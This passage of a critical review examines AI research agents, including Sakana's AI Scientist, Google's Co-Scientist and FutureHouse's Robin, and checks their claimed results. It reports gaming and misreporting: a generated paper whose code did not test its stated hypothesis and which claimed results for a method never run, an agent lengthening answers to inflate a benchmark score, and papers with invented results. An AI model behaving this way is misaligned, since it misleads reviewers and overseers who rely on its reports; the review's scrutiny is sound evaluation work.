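Sakana then submitted three papers generated by the second version to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that welcomes negative results, to test how human reviewers would judge them. The conference's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board agreed to the test. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in total. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

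People helped choose the three papers at several points. The team gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about twenty ideas. They then changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications and got about twenty more. They picked three ideas from the two batches that fitted the theme and looked interesting. The system ran each of the three several times, producing a complete manuscript each time, and the team submitted the best one for each idea. Yamada and colleagues don't give the total number of manuscripts, but there must have been at least six.

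One paper, on a method for training neural networks, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. On the workshop's form, a 6 means "marginally above acceptance threshold". *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026), which covers both versions, reports that the paper ranked in roughly the top 45% of submissions and that the workshop accepted 70%. The other two papers fell short, with one on detecting crop pests scoring 3, 7 and 4, and one on mislabelled training data receiving a 3 in each of its two published reviews.

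The successful paper was never formally accepted, although it is often described that way. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that passed peer review, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the scientific record. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers therefore did no final review, at which they could in theory have rejected the paper. They later said they would most likely have accepted it.

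One acceptance out of three is somewhat below average for this workshop, but three papers are too few to show a real difference. If each paper had a 70% chance, like the average submission, about two of the three would be accepted on average, and one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time. We also can't infer from this result how often the system writes an acceptable paper. If only one manuscript in ten were good enough, but the team made ten for each idea and could always spot a good one, they would have an acceptable paper to submit for about 65% of ideas.

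### What the successful paper found

Neural networks often struggle with new combinations of familiar parts. The system's hypothesis was that a network would handle them better if its internal state changed less from one symbol to the next. It therefore added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = prediction error + λ × average of ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the network's internal state after symbol t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system tested the penalty on short arithmetic problems such as 3+4, using an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test problems right. Adding it made the states change less, as intended, but did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. This negative result was the paper's main finding. The original proposal also included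 machine translation and two standard benchmarks for the problem, but the paper covered only arithmetic.

Sakana's team then checked the code and found serious problems. The penalty applied to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it, rather than to the LSTM's own state. So the experiment did not test the hypothesis as most readers would understand it.

The test data were a bigger problem. The paper described the test problems as unseen, but Yamada and colleagues found that about 57% of them overlapped with the training data. The true overlap may be even higher, because with nine digits and two operators the code can generate only 162 different problems, and 1,000 random training examples would include nearly all of them. A network could pass such a test from memory, so the paper's accuracy figures are very weak evidence of how well it handles new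 combinations, which the study was meant to test.

The system also missed a large effect in its own results. Its paper concluded that adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on the most relevant symbols, made little difference. But the paper's graph showed 100% accuracy with attention, well above the plain LSTM. When the team repeated the test with numbers from 10 to 19, the version with attention scored 56% and the plain LSTM scored 0%.

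Neither of the two reviews the team had permission to publish mentions any of these errors. One of these two reviewers, who gave the paper a 6, indicated on the form that they had quite likely not understood central parts of it.

The team's own reviewers gave the paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards, a borderline accept, and 4 by the standards of the main conference, a borderline reject. They gave the other two papers 3 and 2. The paper on mislabelled data reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, helped only slightly, but the system had written the code for it and never used it. The team concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year.

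### The automated reviewer

Sakana also needed a way to judge far more papers than people could read. The reviewer in the *Nature* paper uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to write five separate reviews of a paper and then make a final decision based on all five. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. They tested papers from 2025 separately, because o4-mini could not have seen those decisions in training.

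| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on papers that the conference accepted and papers that it rejected. On this measure the program does about as well as people, and Sakana AI announced in 2026 that it "matches human performance". But the last two rows show that they err in opposite directions. People reject many papers that another committee would accept, while the program accepts about half of those that the conference rejected.

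This matters when most papers are weak. Suppose that 10 out of 100 generated papers deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the program would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. At the human error rates, 24% would be good.

The comparison with people is also rough, because the human figures cover different papers from a different conference. They come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same submissions. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and notes that no closer comparison was available.

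A more basic worry is that the automated reviewer was tested on papers written by people, although its main use is to score papers written by machines. It reads only the manuscript, not the code, so it could not have detected that the penalty applied to the wrong part of the network. Beel and colleagues found that the 2024 version, which used GPT-4o, missed the most serious faults in their seven manuscripts, although it recommended rejecting all of them. It also recommended rejecting nine of ten human-written papers, five of which people had accepted. The 2024 version may therefore have been too strict, whereas the new one is too lenient, though ten papers is a very small sample. Because the automated reviewer supplied the scores, these problems affect how much weight to put on the finding in *Nature* that newer language models produce better papers.

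### The seven decisions

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), a benchmarking study that included both versions, also calls the first version "fully autonomous". The evidence from the seven decisions is more mixed.

| Decision | First version, 2024 runs | Second version, workshop test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People chose the topic, code, data and example ideas | People gave the workshop's theme, then asked for applied ideas |
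| Hypothesis | System | System |
| Selection | System, using its novelty check; people chose which papers to highlight | People chose 3 of about 40 ideas, then the best manuscript for each |
| Experiment design | System, starting from the template | System, within four fixed stages |
| Execution | System | System, except that people supplied one dataset |
| Analysis | System | System |
| Stopping | Programmers set the limits | Programmers set the rules and budgets; people chose what to submit |

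The exception under execution is the pest paper. The system could not fetch the data it needed, so the team downloaded a dataset and cut it to a tenth of its size.

The second version wrote its own starting code, which had been the largest human contribution to the first version. In the workshop test, though, people did more of the selection. Yamada and colleagues argue that this doesn't count as intervening in the science, because nobody edited the ideas, code, results or text. They compare it to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The *Nature* paper adds that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost.

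This is a good argument that the system wrote the papers, but it doesn't show that the system could have told which ones were worth submitting. Lu and colleagues report that the team selected papers partly by whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Incorrect code is among the system's most common failures, so people were checking for a kind of mistake that the system often misses. Even so, the team submitted a paper with results for a method that the system had never run.

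Sakana could have let the automated reviewer choose the three papers, which would have tested the system's judgment as well as its writing. Yamada and colleagues say they only wanted to know whether at least one paper could pass, and leave the success rate for future work. To measure that rate, they would need to send reviewers a random sample of all the papers the system writes.

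## Google's Co-Scientist: its hypotheses and the laboratory tests of them

Sakana's system could run its own experiments because they were all programs. Google's Co-Scientist works mainly on biomedical questions, where experiments need living cells and people to tend them. The original version therefore produces only a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. Biologists then run the experiments, which test the hypotheses more rigorously than a reviewer's score does.

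*Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) announced the system in February 2025. The *Nature* paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), describes it in full and reports three laboratory validations. The validations used Gemini 2.0, the same generation of language model as in the announcement, so the results are older than they appear from the publication date.

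### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist types in a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns it into a set of criteria, such as novelty and feasibility. A Supervisor agent then hands out tasks to six other agents, each of which is Gemini with its own instructions:

- The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses. One of its methods is a simulated debate, in which the model writes several rounds of argument between imaginary experts and ends with a refined hypothesis.
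- The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick first review, without any searching, removes the obvious failures. Later reviews look for earlier work, break the hypothesis into assumptions to check one by one, and talk through the proposed experiment to find where it might fail.
- The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. It never overwrites the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
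- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and to pair up close rivals.
- The Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up. The system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The system improves during a run through this last step, since the model itself doesn't change. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs against ALS, a disease of the nerve cells. If 90% of reviews point out that a certain drug can't pass from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent picks up the point, and every later review includes a check for it. A mistaken criticism could presumably spread in the same way.

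The Supervisor keeps statistics on which methods produce the winning hypotheses, uses those methods more, and decides when to end the run. It therefore has some freedom to choose the next step, which Sakana's first version mostly lacked. But almost all its choices are about which text to write or read next.

Every hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. The leading hypotheses meet in debates of several turns, and the others in a single comparison, which saves computing. After each match the ratings change according to the Elo system, which comes from chess. In its standard form, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

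E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and A's rating after the match is

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E)

R_A and R_B are the ratings before the match. S is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how much a single match counts. Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 meets a leader rated 1400, with K = 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24. It gains 32 × 0.76 = 24 points if it wins and drops 8 if it loses, and the leader's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

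A 200-point lead in rating means that the Ranking agent should prefer the leading hypothesis in about 76% of matches, not that the hypothesis is 76% likely to be true. Since one side gains what the other loses, the average stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are, and some would finish with high ratings even if all of them were false. Gottweis and colleagues report that the top ratings rise with more computation, that several of the agents improve the output, and that experts liked the output in a small blinded test, but the hypotheses still have to be tested by experiment.

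Co-Scientist contrasts clearly with LawZero's design. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a Bayesian system for finding scientific models, describes Co-Scientist as a search for whatever text scores best with an internal judge, with no posterior over mechanisms, no likelihood and no step that designs experiments. The last point is a little too strong, because Co-Scientist does write experimental protocols. But it has no equivalent of the information-gain formula for working out which experiment would best separate two rival theories.

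### Leukaemia

In the most extensive of the three validations, Gottweis and colleagues looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. They gave the system 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, about 78,000 possible pairs, and chose AML for the laboratory work. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways. The team then tested these five on cultured cells.

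Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the cells' survival. Binimetinib's IC50, the concentration that cuts growth by half, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in the leukaemia cell lines other than NOMO-1. The IC50 was much higher in TK6, a line of non-leukaemic blood cells used as the control.

There was already evidence for these drugs, and doctors had given binimetinib to AML patients. In a phase II trial published in 2019, binimetinib alone had limited effect in heavily treated patients whose cancer had RAS mutations. Co-Scientist's new suggestion was to use it earlier, in untreated patients, where it might make the cancer more sensitive to chemotherapy. The cell experiments used binimetinib alone, so they didn't test this idea.

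Gottweis and colleagues later asked Co-Scientist for a clinical strategy. It recommended binimetinib for frail, heavily treated patients because the drug avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal medicines, which makes it more likely that such patients could take it safely. But these patients seem very similar to those in the disappointing trial.

The second round was a better test of novelty. The team asked for drugs that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no earlier preclinical evidence, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts picked nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6 from its list, and only KIRA6 was clearly active.

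| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times as sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | about a fifth as sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | about a tenth as sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose high enough to halve the growth of MOLM-13 would harm the non-leukaemic control cells more than the MOLM-13 cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require more cell lines of both kinds.

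The two failures are also less certain than they look. Gottweis and colleagues report that nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect on MOLM-13, the cell line where KIRA6 did worst. KIRA6 would have looked much less promising if they had judged it on MOLM-13 alone, so either of the other two drugs might still work on KG-1a.

Co-Scientist's own review rated the KIRA6 idea as moderately novel, which seems about right. Researchers had already explored IRE1α, the protein that KIRA6 blocks, as a target in AML, but the review found no earlier use of KIRA6 itself. However, according to the Co-Scientist paper, the system reads mainly open-access papers and sees few negative results. If a laboratory had tried KIRA6 on leukaemia cells, seen no effect and moved on, Co-Scientist would probably have missed the result.

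In total, the team tested eight single drugs and found four active. It's hard to judge this result because the team reports no comparison group, and many drugs slow the growth of cells in a dish. The oncologists may also deserve much of the credit for the first round, since they chose the five candidates from 30. Comparisons with a single model call and a random draw, as suggested for the wheat fungus, would help here too.

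#### Combinations

Gottweis and colleagues also asked for drugs that work better together than separately. For pairs, they measured this with the combination index:

CI = d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂

D₁ and D₂ are the doses at which each drug alone would have a given effect, and d₁ and d₂ are the doses that have the same effect together. An index below 1 means synergy, and one above 1 means the drugs weaken each other's effect. For example, if two drugs need 100 nM and 200 nM alone but only 30 nM and 40 nM together, the index is 30/100 + 40/200 = 0.5.

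The team tested seven combinations of two or three drugs in two leukaemia cell lines. Most of the results in MOLM-13 were synergistic, while those in KG-1a were a mix of synergy and antagonism. One pair, palbociclib and selinexor, was synergistic in both lines.

For triples, the result depends heavily on the standard of comparison, and the team used two. Suppose three drugs each block 30% of growth on their own. Under the "highest single agent" standard, anything above 30% is synergy. Under the Bliss standard, the combination must block more than 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, the amount expected if the drugs act independently. A triple that blocks 50% is therefore synergistic by the first standard and antagonistic by the second. The heat maps for one triple also show only the most favourable result across the third drug's doses, which makes synergy look more common than it is.

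The combination experiments used eleven drugs, which could form 55 pairs and 165 triples. The team could have tested a few of these, chosen at random, to learn whether Co-Scientist's choices were better than chance.

The paper calls the experiments a viability check and warns that a drug that does well in a dish can still fail in the body for many reasons.

### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Biologists at Stanford asked Co-Scientist to suggest targets for treating it among epigenetic modifiers, which affect whether genes are active without changing the DNA sequence. Experts selected three of its top-ranked targets, and the system identified drugs that act on them. The biologists tested the drugs on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory.

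Drugs for two of the three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved to treat a cancer. Organoids are closer to a real liver than a single cell line is, but they can't show whether a drug would help a patient.

Gottweis and colleagues call the targets novel and present vorinostat as an unexpected connection between cancer and fibrosis. If other laboratories had already shown that vorinostat or similar drugs reduce scarring, Co-Scientist retrieved a promising idea rather than generating a new one. The *Nature* paper only summarises the fibrosis study and doesn't review earlier research the way it does for KIRA6. It also gives no results for targets that people chose without the system, so it can't show how much Co-Scientist added.

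Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin as largely straightforward, along the lines of "this drug will work for that". This is a fair description of the two drug studies. Such hypotheses can be very valuable, but they don't obviously need an agent. Given a fixed list of drugs and diseases, an ordinary program could use a model to score every pair.

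### Bacterial gene transfer

In the third validation, Co-Scientist had to propose how cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands) had spread across many species of bacteria. These are pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel in a capsid, a protein shell like that of a phage, which is a virus that infects bacteria. A phage also has a tail, which it uses to attach to a bacterium. A given tail fits only certain bacteria, so the wide spread of cf-PICIs was puzzling.

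José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found that cf-PICIs can enter different species because they use tails from different phages. They had not yet published this when they asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs enter different species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails to widen their range of hosts.

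People, not Co-Scientist, made this discovery, but the setup is still a useful test. The system couldn't copy the answer from a published paper, and the laboratory evidence was independent of it, so checking the answer didn't depend on the model's own judgment.

The main doubt is how easily the system could have guessed the unpublished answer from the clues it had. Gottweis and colleagues say that it received "only minimal background information", but it could also search what the Imperial team and others had already published about these elements. The question was also a clue, because a biologist who knows that cf-PICIs form their own capsids might well ask where the tails come from.

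The size of the achievement depends on how many plausible mechanisms earlier papers had left open. Picking the right one from four would provide 2 bits of information, and from a thousand about 10 bits. One way to estimate how open the question was would be to give it, with the same papers, to specialists who hadn't heard the result and see how often they rank the phage-tail mechanism first.

One success also isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The Imperial researchers chose the question, and Penadés and Costa co-wrote the *Nature* paper that says the hypothesis "precisely matched" their finding. It would be more informative to collect questions with unpublished answers from fifty laboratories, run the system on all of them, and have outsiders judge whether its hypotheses match the answers.

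### The seven decisions

| Decision | Leukaemia | Liver fibrosis | Gene transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, who knew the answer |
| Hypothesis | System, with expert guidance in the first round | System | System |
| Selection | System ranked the drugs; experts picked 5 of 30, then 3 more | System ranked the targets; experts picked 3 | System ranked the hypotheses; the top one matched |
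| Experiment design | People, with the system helping to choose cell lines | People, using an existing organoid method | People, independently of the system |
| Execution | People | People | People |
| Analysis | People, with statistical software | People | People |
| Stopping | System ended its own run; people ended the study | Same | Same |

Co-Scientist contributed mainly to two of the seven decisions, hypothesis and selection, and it shared selection with people. In the search for leukaemia combinations, writing the prompt took an expert less than an hour, and reviewing and selecting the candidates took about three hours. These steps took a similar amount of time in the other two studies. These times exclude the laboratory work, which accounts for most of the labour in such a project.

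Those few hours may have mattered a lot. Scientists can also change the goal during a run, write their own reviews and enter their own hypotheses in the tournament, where the system may combine them with its own. Anyone crediting the system with an idea therefore needs the record of the run as well as the final list of hypotheses. Google has published the prompts and an outline of the program, but not the full source code, so outsiders can't simply repeat the work.

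### The version that runs equipment

In August 2026 a Google team extended Co-Scientist to cover experiments and writing papers. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the system in materials science, biology and computer science. According to TechFeed (2026), a Japanese news service, people led the work on making a new material, collaborated with the system in biology, and set it up to work alone in computer science.

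#### Growing materials

The materials experiments used a furnace for chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react and leave a thin layer of material on a surface. Published recipes often fail in a different furnace, and researchers can spend weeks adjusting them. The team described its equipment and chemicals to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning model, which wrote a recipe within minutes and translated it into code for the furnace.

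Three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂, grew as single layers at the first attempt. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), reports that the team had never grown MoSe₂ or WS₂ in this furnace, and that at least five repeat runs confirmed the results. This is good evidence that the model can adapt known chemistry to a particular machine. But people still loaded the samples, and the crystals were smaller and less even than those from optimised recipes. Schmidgall told reporters that nobody yet knows whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

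A harder task was to find a safer way to make Ti₃C₂Tₓ, a layered material in the MXene family. The usual methods use dangerous etching chemicals or a toxic gas. Co-Scientist suggested hexachloroethane as a replacement ingredient and generated 272 candidate recipes. Researchers chose among the top-ranked ones and refined them over 25 rounds of experiments, producing a layered crystal that looks a lot like the target. Schmidgall and colleagues say they still need to confirm its atomic structure. The yield was low, and much of the material oxidised.

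At first only 11.5% of attempts to reproduce the crystal succeeded. The researchers traced the problem to worn seals that let oxygen into the furnace. After they cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, the success rate rose to 68%. A system given only the recipes and the failures might have kept changing a recipe that was already good enough. So people made an important decision about how to run the experiment, even though the system had written the instructions.

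#### Predicting colonies

The biology task concerned engineered *E. coli*, whose colonies change shape with the concentration of the chemical IPTG. The system received pictures of colonies at some concentrations and had to predict how they would look at the concentrations in between. On three of four measures of shape, its predictions did not differ significantly from unpublished laboratory results. On the fourth, the colonies it predicted were too round.

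This could save laboratory time, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence of a match, especially with few samples. The team acknowledges that the system was filling gaps between known conditions, and a simple curve through the neighbouring measurements might work as well. Predicting how a new genetic circuit behaves would be harder.

#### Designing a medical question-answerer

In computer science, the team asked Co-Scientist for an agent that answers medical questions well, but took no part in designing it. Co-Scientist proposed designs, wrote the code, ran tests and revised the designs in response to errors. The result was Agent_H, which writes 28 to 48 candidate answers to a question, uses judge models to eliminate candidates through pairwise comparisons, and then checks and shortens the winner. The design closely resembles Co-Scientist's own tournament and takes about 40 to 80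 model calls per question.

Agent_H beat six leading models on two versions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. But early in the project, the system had raised its score just by making the answers very long. Much of the advantage disappeared after people added a penalty for length.

Three doctors then compared Agent_H's answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 106 questions, without knowing which was which. Agent_H did significantly better on one of nine measures, the risk of harm, and the other eight showed no significant difference. If each comparison used the usual 5% threshold and the nine were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference 37% of the time. The improvement may be real, but it is far smaller than the benchmark scores suggest. The system in this project, the most autonomous of the projects, had been optimising a score that agreed poorly with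 doctors' judgments.

#### Writing papers

The new version also writes complete papers. In a double-blind study, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of 150 generated papers. The team had added two safeguards, a reward that penalises invention and plagiarism, and a checker that compares the numbers in a paper with the logs of the code. TechFeed gives these results:

| Problem | With the safeguards | Without them | Another system |
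|---|---|---|---|
| Invented main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely invented data | 0% | – | 44% |
| Text close to plagiarism | 16% | – | 60% |

The large drop from 46% to 4% came from safeguards around the research rather than from giving the system more freedom. Schmidgall said the papers still sometimes describe a method that differs from the code, as Sakana's did, and sometimes report only the favourable results. Checking the numbers against a log can't catch either problem, because the numbers may all be correct.

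#### A robot for handling liquids

In October 2026 Google described another laboratory project. An agent designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to plan the next round. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, 张 (2026) reports that the software keeps a digital copy of the workbench and checks for collisions, empty pipettes and wrong containers before the robot moves. In one search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, a control experiment showed that an apparently better candidate did not recognise the protein. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers still review the molecules and protocols and supervise the robot.

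## Agentic systems that plan or interpret laboratory experiments

Google connected Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment in 2026, but other groups had connected AI to robots by 2023. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, an unrelated chemistry system built on GPT-4. Coscientist combines literature searches, planning, running code and designing experiments, according to a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*. It planned and ran palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, which showed that a language model could operate laboratory equipment, but chemists already used these reactions routinely to join carbon atoms.

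### The A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. The lab started with a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured how the product scattered X-rays, and other models used the pattern to identify what had formed. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the results so far to choose another recipe. The A-Lab did not use a general-purpose language model to plan the work.

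The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new. The main problem was disorder. The database describes every crystal as ordered, with each element in its own positions, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that were already known.

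In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also checked the X-ray patterns by hand, found four of the successes inconclusive, and removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected count, 36 of 57, includes partly disordered versions of targets, so it measures how often the A-Lab made roughly what people asked for and is weak evidence of how many materials the lab discovered.

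People also find novelty hard to check. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable. Only three formed an ordered structure that a database had predicted and no one had reported before. The team found three other products already reported in the literature, but only after a later, more thorough search. They contrast their results with those of a group that made 15 of its 16 targets after restricting itself to one chemical family. The choice of targets can therefore matter a great deal, and people chose the targets for the A-Lab.

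The corrected paper also shows roughly how much the A-Lab gained by choosing its own next experiment. The first recipes, based on similar materials in the literature, produced 30 of the 36 successes. The algorithm that learned from failures found working recipes for the other six and improved the yield of three more targets.

### How Robin works

FutureHouse's Robin chooses what to test and analyses the data, while people do all the laboratory work. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts with only the name of a disease.

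An agent called Crow searches the literature and writes short summaries. A language model uses these to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and Crow writes a report on how to study each one in cultured cells. A second language model compares the reports in pairs, and the top-ranked report determines the experiment. Robin then proposes 30 drugs, an agent called Falcon writes a longer report on each, and another round of pairwise comparisons ranks them.

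After people do the experiment, they upload the data and name the kind of analysis they want. The third agent, Finch, writes and runs the code. Finch may make different choices each time, such as which cells to exclude as dead, so Robin can launch ten separate analyses and look for conclusions that most of them share. Robin then suggests a follow-up experiment or a new set of drugs.

In the version of Robin that produced the results, a model chose which tool to call next. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that it almost always called the tools in the same order, so they replaced this choice with a fixed sequence of code. This is some of the most direct evidence available on what autonomy adds, and it suggests that letting the model choose the next step added very little at the level of the overall plan. Finch still chooses its own steps within an analysis, but it relies heavily on prompts that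 specialists have written for each kind of data.

Specialists also shaped the ranking by comparing pairs of Robin's drug proposals. Another model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the specialists' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance with 30 candidates. If the same choices were used both to write the instructions and to test the judge, that reuse accounts for some of the agreement.

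### The search for an eye drug

Dry age-related macular degeneration is a major cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin searched 151 papers and suggested boosting phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium. The cells of this layer swallow the waste that the eye's light-sensing cells shed, but do so less well in people with the disease. Robin then drew on about 400 more papers to propose drugs.

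The team tested the top five candidates on ARPE-19, a standard line of human retinal cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because these were available. A drug that helps cells swallow beads might not help them as much with the waste they clear in the eye.

One of the five, Y-27632, increased the uptake of beads. It blocks the enzyme ROCK and is mainly a laboratory chemical. Robin recommended measuring its effect on gene activity, and Finch found that ABCA1, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had become three times as active. Ghareeb and colleagues don't yet know whether Y-27632 causes this directly or whether anything that increases phagocytosis would do the same.

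Robin then proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. The size of its effect depends on who did the analysis:

| Source | Uptake of beads compared with untreated cells |
|---|---|
| Finch, 2025 preprint | 7.5 times |
| Human analysis of the same data | 1.75 times |
| *Nature* paper, 2026 | 1.89 times |

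The first figure is a 650% increase and the second is a 75% increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, except that the human analyst also corrected for background light, which was minimal. This difference doesn't explain such a large gap. The *Nature* figure, which comes from Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents* (2026), is close to the human one. The same article reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, but in the preprint the human analysis confirmed only the direction of the effect, not its size.

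It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632. The team tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, because it took its doses from earlier papers and used the highest one proposed. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need several doses and longer treatment. Their methods section lists doses for 21 compounds, but the two rounds they describe account for only 16. The other five may have been controls, but calculating Robin's success rate would require knowing whether they were.

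The second round built on a laboratory result from the first, which Sakana's and Google's original systems could not do. But the system went from result to new hypothesis only once, and after one ROCK inhibitor had worked, another that was already approved for use in the eye was an obvious candidate.

### Was ripasudil a new idea?

Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration because of their effect on phagocytosis. The parts of this idea were older:

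- **The strategy.** Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already screened for drugs that increase phagocytosis in these cells.
- **The type of drug.** A 2021 paper by Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann, which the preprint cites, reported that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in retinal cells that lack an important receptor. Robin's own search had also found a paper in which Y-27632 helped cells from human donors.
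- **The use in eye disease.** Researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina.

That leaves the connection between these facts and the choice of ripasudil. Some people on Twitter called it obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse replied that people can debate how obvious it was, but that it will help patients in the end. The benefit to patients is still a hope, but his point about obviousness is fair, since for many useful drugs it took years for someone to make an obvious connection. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, whose commentary Clinical Laboratory International summarises, similarly said that the hypotheses from Robin and Google's system that passed their tests largely recombined known facts.

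FutureHouse's claims became more modest between the preprint and the *Nature* paper. The preprint claimed "a novel treatment" and the automation of "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". The *Nature* abstract, as Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) quotes it, instead mentions "promising therapeutic candidates" and the automation of hypothesis generation and data analysis.

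The *Nature* paper also estimates that Robin cuts the thinking time in one discovery cycle from 872–937 human hours, or more than five months at 40 hours a week, to less than two hours. An expert on these cells who already knew about ROCK inhibitors would probably need less than five months to shortlist five drugs.

### Kosmos: twelve hours of data analysis

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a company whose scientific leaders also belong to FutureHouse. People give it a research objective and a dataset from completed experiments, and it looks for discoveries in the data. It does not plan or run laboratory experiments.

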